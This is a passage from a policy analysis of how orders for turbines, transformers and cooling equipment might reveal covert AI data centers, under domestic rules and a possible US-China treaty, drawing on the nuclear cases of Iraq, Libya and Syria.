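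A domestic authority would probably do better with routine turbine reports that give the maker space to add concerns, and a separate hotline for the maker's staff. Engineers could then report what they saw at the site without having to persuade their employer to accuse a customer.

### Sites too small for an equipment threshold

Cooling equipment gives the clearest lower limit for a reporting threshold. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so 5 MW is about the lowest threshold at which the equipment stands out. A site just below 5 MW could hold about 3,100 H100s by Parshall's figures, or enough Rubin chips to equal about 17,700 H100s. The law in the example would require the operator of the Rubin site to register, but would not require its suppliers to report the cooling equipment.

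Lowering the threshold to 1 MW would bring in central chillers, which Koopmanschap and Barten say are found in 3% of US commercial buildings, or roughly 177,000. Some of these chillers are smaller than 1 MW, but many hospitals, hotels and offices would be buying reportable equipment. At 0.1 MW, a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container and can use packaged air-conditioning units. About 43% of commercial buildings, or some 2.5 million, have such units. No authority could follow up that many orders, so Parshall's sites of 16, 128 and 2,048 chips would all fall below any practical threshold unless one buyer's orders for many sites together exceeded it.

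The authority could instead require reports on specific types of equipment. Parshall notes that the most efficient AI servers need liquid cooling, which requires specialized equipment not found in ordinary buildings. Reports on that equipment could reveal some sites below 5 MW while covering far fewer lawful buyers. But a small site could also use air-cooled servers, which by Parshall's figures need only about 20% more power for the same computing capacity. Such a site would be easier to find through its chips, its electricity meter or the people who maintain it.

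## When supplier reporting would expose a state breaking a treaty

A government hiding a cluster on its own territory controls most of the records that would expose a company hiding one. It can have the utility omit the site from its records, exempt the site from permits and tell domestic equipment makers not to report their sales. A foreign verifier, meaning another member state or an international body that checks compliance, therefore has to work from satellite images, intelligence and records kept in other countries.

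A government that meant to break a treaty could classify permit documents or never create them, and that loss alone would make AI clusters harder to detect. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that developers in western China named the restricted chips in their permit filings. They apparently saw no reason to hide their plans from Chinese officials. The average site would hold about 2,900 chips and need about 6 MW, so it would be hard to pick out by satellite, and no image would identify the chips.

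Suppose a treaty requires each member to declare every cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and lets inspectors visit an undeclared site if they can give a good reason. Koopmanschap and Barten expect declarations to bring most existing chips under control when a state joins. If members then track every new chip, inspectors need to search only for chips that a state held back when it joined. The state may still have to build a facility to run those chips, so equipment orders could remain useful for some years after the supply of hidden chips had stopped.

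### Importers, manufacturers and states outside the treaty

The value of supplier reports depends mostly on where the state gets its equipment. In the table, the baseline rate covers only satellite images and intelligence because the verifier has no utility data or permit records. The table assumes that the suppliers' home countries take part in the reporting scheme. All percentages are illustrative.

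| State | Baseline rate | Conditional rate | Added detection | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member that imports its equipment | 50% | 50% | 25 points | Questions, then inspection |
| Member that makes its own | 50% | 4% | 2 points | The same, but seldom prompted by an order |
| Importer outside the treaty | 40% | 40% | 24 points | Refusal of further sales |

A state that imports its turbines can't alter the maker's copy of the order. Owners of large turbines also usually depend on the maker for spare parts and major repairs, so its service staff know where each turbine is and roughly how much it runs. If makers had to report servicing as well as sales, the verifier would have several chances to notice a turbine in the wrong place.

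A state that makes its own equipment can supply a covert site entirely from companies it controls. Foreign makers would know only about the equipment the state imported, and it could use all of that at lawful sites.

A state outside the treaty has made no declaration to compare with the orders, and it doesn't have to admit inspectors. The supplier countries could still refuse to sell to it. In the control regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, members by default deny transfers of chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Extending that rule to power equipment would be much harder to justify, because most transformers and turbines serve homes, hospitals and factories. A milder rule would require an export license for only the largest orders, which would give governments the same information as a supplier report and let them block a sale.

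### Who depends on whose equipment

Gas turbines are the clearest example of dependence on foreign makers. The three largest makers are based in the US, Germany and Japan, so most countries that want a large turbine have to buy it from abroad.

China is a partial exception. Its manufacturers built large gas turbines with foreign partners for many years, and one of them now makes a 50 MW model of its own design. China also needs gas turbines less, because it gets most of its electricity from coal and renewables and builds those power plants itself. A covert Chinese site would therefore probably not involve the kind of turbine order that could expose an off-grid company in the US.

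China probably imports few complete transformers either. Its factories supply the world's largest electricity grid and have also exported to American customers, including xAI. Chinese makers have imported some specialized parts for the largest units, such as tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage while it is running. But a company that sells tap changers to a transformer factory usually has no reason to know where the finished transformer will go.

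The suppliers of large chillers in China are more mixed, because several American and Japanese brands build them there alongside Chinese competitors. A foreign parent company might have copies of the orders. However, Chinese law already bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts and police without official approval, and a government hiding a cluster would have a strong reason to extend that rule to a treaty body.

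These judgments about transformers and chillers are based on who makes and exports the equipment, not on customs figures. A government should check its rival's imports of this equipment, broken down by rating, before it concedes anything for access to supplier records.

The US is much more exposed to supplier reporting than China, since it imports most of its large transformers. If all transformer makers had to report to a treaty body, a Chinese verifier might learn more about American sites than an American verifier would learn about Chinese ones. The US might therefore refuse this requirement, or offer to accept it in return for something more useful, such as inspections.

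### The claim that China controls the industrial base

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, warn more broadly that China could delay shipments of generators, transformers and other critical parts because it controls "the industrial base that is making most of them". The brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including executives who design and build data centers.

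In context, "them" may refer only to the parts that American data centers already buy from China, which would make the statement nearly true by definition. Elsewhere they go further, saying that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain components made in China and that only Chinese companies make some of the components at risk. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, summarizes this by saying that many critical components are mostly or exclusively built in China.

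Harris and Harris give no trade or production figures for power or cooling equipment to support the claim. The only market share they cite in that discussion is for ASPEED, a Taiwanese company that makes 70% of the world's server-management chips. Their interviews are good evidence that American builders worry about Chinese parts, but weaker evidence about world production. The claim is wrong for large gas turbines. It may be right for some transformer parts, though a substation with one Chinese component could still contain a Korean transformer.

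If China's own factories can supply a covert site, China can keep the site out of foreign suppliers' order books even if it doesn't dominate the world market.

Harris and Harris also write that if waits for Chinese equipment lengthen mysteriously, China is quietly sending the equipment to its own facilities. This would be a very weak signal of diversion. Waits for transformers in the US have already grown several-fold, mostly because of rising demand, and Harris and Harris concede that buyers would blame demand or shipping problems. A covert project would also have a tiny effect on waits, since an order for 1.5 GW of gas turbines would take up eight or nine days of the world's production capacity. And even if China did divert equipment to its own data centers, it might declare all of those data centers.

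### A covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends that the US and China agree to slow AI development. In the scenario, this deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. The project's forecasters estimate with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation.

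The reported median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. The branch of the story in which China cheats uses about 500,000, in a world that has about 200 million at the start of 2029. With that world total, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, which includes both 500,000 and 1.5 million.

*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5%. It explains that most chips are in data centers too big to hide and customer records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC would locate the rest. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that states could declare.

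Customer records may not be very reliable. According to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to buy over two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. TSMC, the supplier, knew how many it had sold but not who was really buying them. By Epoch AI's median estimate, chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would make up roughly a third of the country's computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten add that researchers have matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million unmatched. Chips with known owners may still be at unknown addresses.

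If chip records fail to locate 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the sites' power needs might still reveal them. The earlier rule of thumb gives 1.5 GW, but the figure depends heavily on the type of chip. The Huawei row scales up the Horinger site and adds 40% for cooling and other loads.

| Chips at the covert sites | Power for 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 0.4 GW |
| Rule of thumb | 1.5 GW |
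| Actual H100s | 3 GW |
| Huawei chips | 4.4 GW |

A project that relied on Huawei's chips would need about ten times as much power as one that smuggled in NVIDIA's newest chips. Export controls that keep the best chips out of China therefore also make a covert Chinese project easier to detect.

In the next table, the 1.5 GW is assumed to be split across fifteen sites of 100 MW each. The order times come from the earlier timeline, which is based on waits outside China, so Chinese factories may well deliver faster.

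| Equipment | Illustrative quantity | Order placed before start-up | Likely supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines, if the sites are off the grid | 30 of 50 MW | 42 to 66 months | Foreign or Chinese |
| Main transformers, including spares | 45 of 50 MW | 35 months | Chinese |
| Cooling | 1.5 GW, or about 50 towers like those at Google's Omaha building | 14 months | Factories in China |

If the sites were to start running on the day the treaty took effect, all of these orders would come before the chip diversion, which begins twelve months before that date. A reporting duty that started with the treaty would miss them all. The treaty would have to make suppliers disclose past orders, going back at least five and a half years for turbines and three for transformers.

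States also tend to stock up when they expect a restriction. According to IFP, news of planned US controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, leaked nearly six months early, and Huawei bought a year's supply. Negotiations over an AI treaty would probably take longer than six months and be hard to keep secret. A state that depended on foreign turbines could use that time to order extra ones for plausible public projects.

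China could instead store the chips and build the sites after the deal. It would then order equipment while verifiers were watching, but mostly from its own factories, and it might not need much new equipment. An aluminum smelter producing a million tonnes a year uses about 1.5 GW, so a few closed industrial plants could supply the grid connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a nuclear-armed state might be able to power a site covertly without buying a turbine.

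If China used fifteen 100 MW sites, each would be large enough for satellites to photograph its cooling equipment. China could reduce that risk by using more and smaller sites, such as 300 sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents each, but then many more people would have to keep the secret. Foreign suppliers would see little in either case. Their most useful record might be of a single unusual purchase, such as a specialized cooling part that Chinese firms couldn't yet make, and China could avoid even that purchase by accepting less efficient cooling.

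In a reply to a reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the project estimated a roughly 10% chance that such a covert effort would reach AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. If supplier reports caught 4% of the projects that would otherwise succeed, as in the table for a state that makes its own equipment, that chance would fall to 9.6%. If China imported its equipment and the reports caught 50% of those projects, it would fall to 5%.

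The same reply gave about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then. If a quarrel over order books raised that chance by half a percentage point, it would cancel the 0.4-point gain, assuming the two outcomes were equally bad. Both probabilities are rough guesses from a model, but the comparison holds over a wide range of values. For an agreement between the US and China, supplier reporting is worth including only if neither side objects much.

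### What happened in Iraq, Libya and Syria

Three states that hid nuclear programs give some idea of how supplier records, images and human sources work together. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s but largely missed its weapons program until 1991. Allison and Herzog name undeclared sites and foreign procurement as two of the loopholes that the discovery exposed.

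Iraq's suppliers held much of the evidence of its nuclear program. European companies, many of them German, had sold it machine tools, special steel and technical help for its centrifuges, which enrich uranium. No international body collected records of those sales, so nobody could add them up. Satellite images didn't make up for the missing records. At the start of the 1991 war, US planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. An Iraqi defector provided the breakthrough on Iraq's largest enrichment effort, which used giant magnets instead of centrifuges. Satellite images then became much more useful, because analysts knew what the equipment looked like and could direct inspectors to where Iraq was moving it.

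Supplier reporting might have been decisive in exposing Iraq's centrifuge program if the exporting countries had pooled their records. It would have helped less with the magnets, because Iraq made more of that equipment itself from ordinary industrial materials.

Investigators found Libya's nuclear program through its supply chain. Libya bought centrifuges from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. The network had parts made by a company in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai. The Malaysian company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Routine reports from the company would have listed a Dubai trading company as the buyer and given an innocent purpose. American and British intelligence had sources inside the network and knew which ship to stop. In October 2003 the ship was diverted to Italy, where officials found the parts, and Libya gave up its program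 two months later. Satellite images contributed little because Libya had not yet built a large enrichment plant.

American analysts had seen the large building that housed Syria's reactor in the eastern desert in images before they knew what it was. Syria had covered the reactor with a false roof and walls and ran its cooling water through buried pipes, so the building had no cooling tower. Israel obtained photographs from inside it in 2007 and bombed it that September. The main supplier was North Korea, which would never have reported the sale. The IAEA later questioned Syria about efforts to buy pumping equipment and graphite, which a reactor of that type would need. Syria answered that the purchases had civilian uses, including water supply.

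The pumps are probably the closest parallel to a chiller order. Alone, they proved nothing, since a dry country buys many pumps. But an analyst who had known in 2006 that large pumps were heading toward an unexplained building near the Euphrates would have had good reason to look harder. As far as public accounts show, nobody connected the pumps to the building before the photographs arrived.

No routine supplier report exposed the program in any of the three cases. But no general duty to report existed at the time, so this is only weak evidence against reporting. The cases are also a biased sample, since nobody can study a program that was never found. Still, a human source mattered in Iraq and Libya, and photographs from inside the building mattered in Syria. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence as highly feasible and available in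 less than a year.

Supplier records should be weaker evidence of a covert AI project than of a nuclear weapons program, because electrical transformers have far more innocent uses than centrifuge parts. The amount of equipment an AI project needs partly makes up for this. A covert 1.5 GW project needs dozens of machines that weigh many tons each, while Libya's centrifuge parts fitted into five shipping containers.

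### Checking a state's declaration

After Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, the IAEA's members introduced the Additional Protocol, a stronger safeguards agreement that states can choose to accept. A government that accepts it reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment, including the quantity, destination and date. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm what it received. An AI treaty could use the same arrangement for large turbines and transformers.

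Suppose a member state that makes no turbines declares its clusters and power plants, and foreign makers report shipping it 24 turbines of 100 MW each. The declaration and public records account for 22. The verifier asks about the other two, and the state might answer that one is a spare and the other is at a desalination plant. The verifier can easily check both answers with a satellite image or a visit. If neither turbine is where the state says it is, the verifier has found up to 200 MW of generating capacity that somebody is hiding or has resold.

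This check can expose a false declaration even if nobody knows where the covert site is. It also makes lying riskier, because the state must sign its declaration without knowing exactly what the suppliers have reported. The verifier should therefore collect the order books first and publish nothing until every member has declared.

Comparing a state's declarations with foreign suppliers' reports is much less useful when the state buys most of its equipment at home. Suppose China declared 100 GW of equipment at its data centers and foreign makers had supplied 5% of it. Even if their reports matched the declaration perfectly, they would not verify the other 95 GW. Diplomats might still present the match as proof of compliance, which would be worse than having no check.

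A treaty also needs to limit how often the verifier raises a question. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counts 633 large or very large data centers in China in 2023, along with 60 "intelligent computing" centers and 14 national supercomputing centers. If supplier data wrongly raised doubts about 1% of those 707 sites, the verifier would have seven to resolve, and at 5% it would have 35. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Under a similar limit, clearing 35 lawful sites could take two years. A domestic authority could send an official to each one.

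### Using an order to justify an inspection

The verifier can show a supplier record to other people, an advantage over intelligence that detection rates don't capture. Baker and colleagues describe national intelligence as more adversarial than the other main layers of verification and harder for third parties to check. A government that learned of a covert site from a spy might be unable to say so without endangering the spy, but with supplier records it could point to ten unexplained transformers and ask where they went.

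In such a case, the order wouldn't help the verifier find the site, but it could still be decisive. This may be the best argument for using supplier reporting against a state with good counterintelligence. The argument holds only if a foreign record of the order exists, so it again applies mainly to states that import their equipment.

The accused state could refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation, and that in nuclear agreements others could presume it points to something worse. A treaty might, for example, give a member 30 days to account for an unmatched turbine before inspectors could demand access to the turbine's last known address. The member would then face consequences for an unexplained order even if the order fell well short of proving that a cluster existed.

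That rule would need a high equipment threshold. A state with an ordinary, disorganized power sector will lose track of some small transformers, and accusing it over each one would quickly discredit the system.

### When the supplier's own government interferes

The countries that host the suppliers have their own interests. The US, where GE Vernova is based, would be a party to any major AI treaty and a rival of the state under suspicion. Its government could withhold a record to protect an ally or an exporter, or to conceal its own covert site. It could also delay a report, or invent an order to justify an inspection it wanted for other reasons. In Iraq's case, exporting countries had commercial reasons not to look closely at what their companies were selling.

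Supplier reporting could also miss purchases from countries outside the agreement. Rodriguez and Cox describe an agreement that would begin with the US and China and later include every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. A country that made transformers but had no role in AI could stay outside and keep its orders private, so a state planning to cheat would buy there.

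A report loses value if other members even suspect that the supplier's government fabricated it. In the earlier example, a satellite image and an unmatched order together gave a probability of about 55%. The order's likelihood ratio of 60 assumed that unmatched orders appear in 60% of covert cases and 1% of lawful ones. If other members think the supplier's government would fabricate an order in another 2% of lawful cases, the ratio falls to 20 (60% ÷ 3%) and the probability to about 29%, just under the 30% that would justify an inspection.

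Reports would be harder to falsify if suppliers sent each one directly to the treaty body when they received the order, instead of passing it through their governments years later. Several members could also hold sealed copies, so that any later change would be obvious. A government could still make a company file a false report, but it would have to do so before it knew which site it wanted to accuse.

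The verifier could also look for evidence that the supplier's government doesn't control. Moving a large transformer takes a ship, a port crane and a special road or rail vehicle, so companies in several countries may have records of the journey. The buyer's bank might also have a record of the payment. If the shipping company's records and a commercial satellite image both place the transformer at the suspected plot, the other members hardly need to trust the government that first reported the sale.
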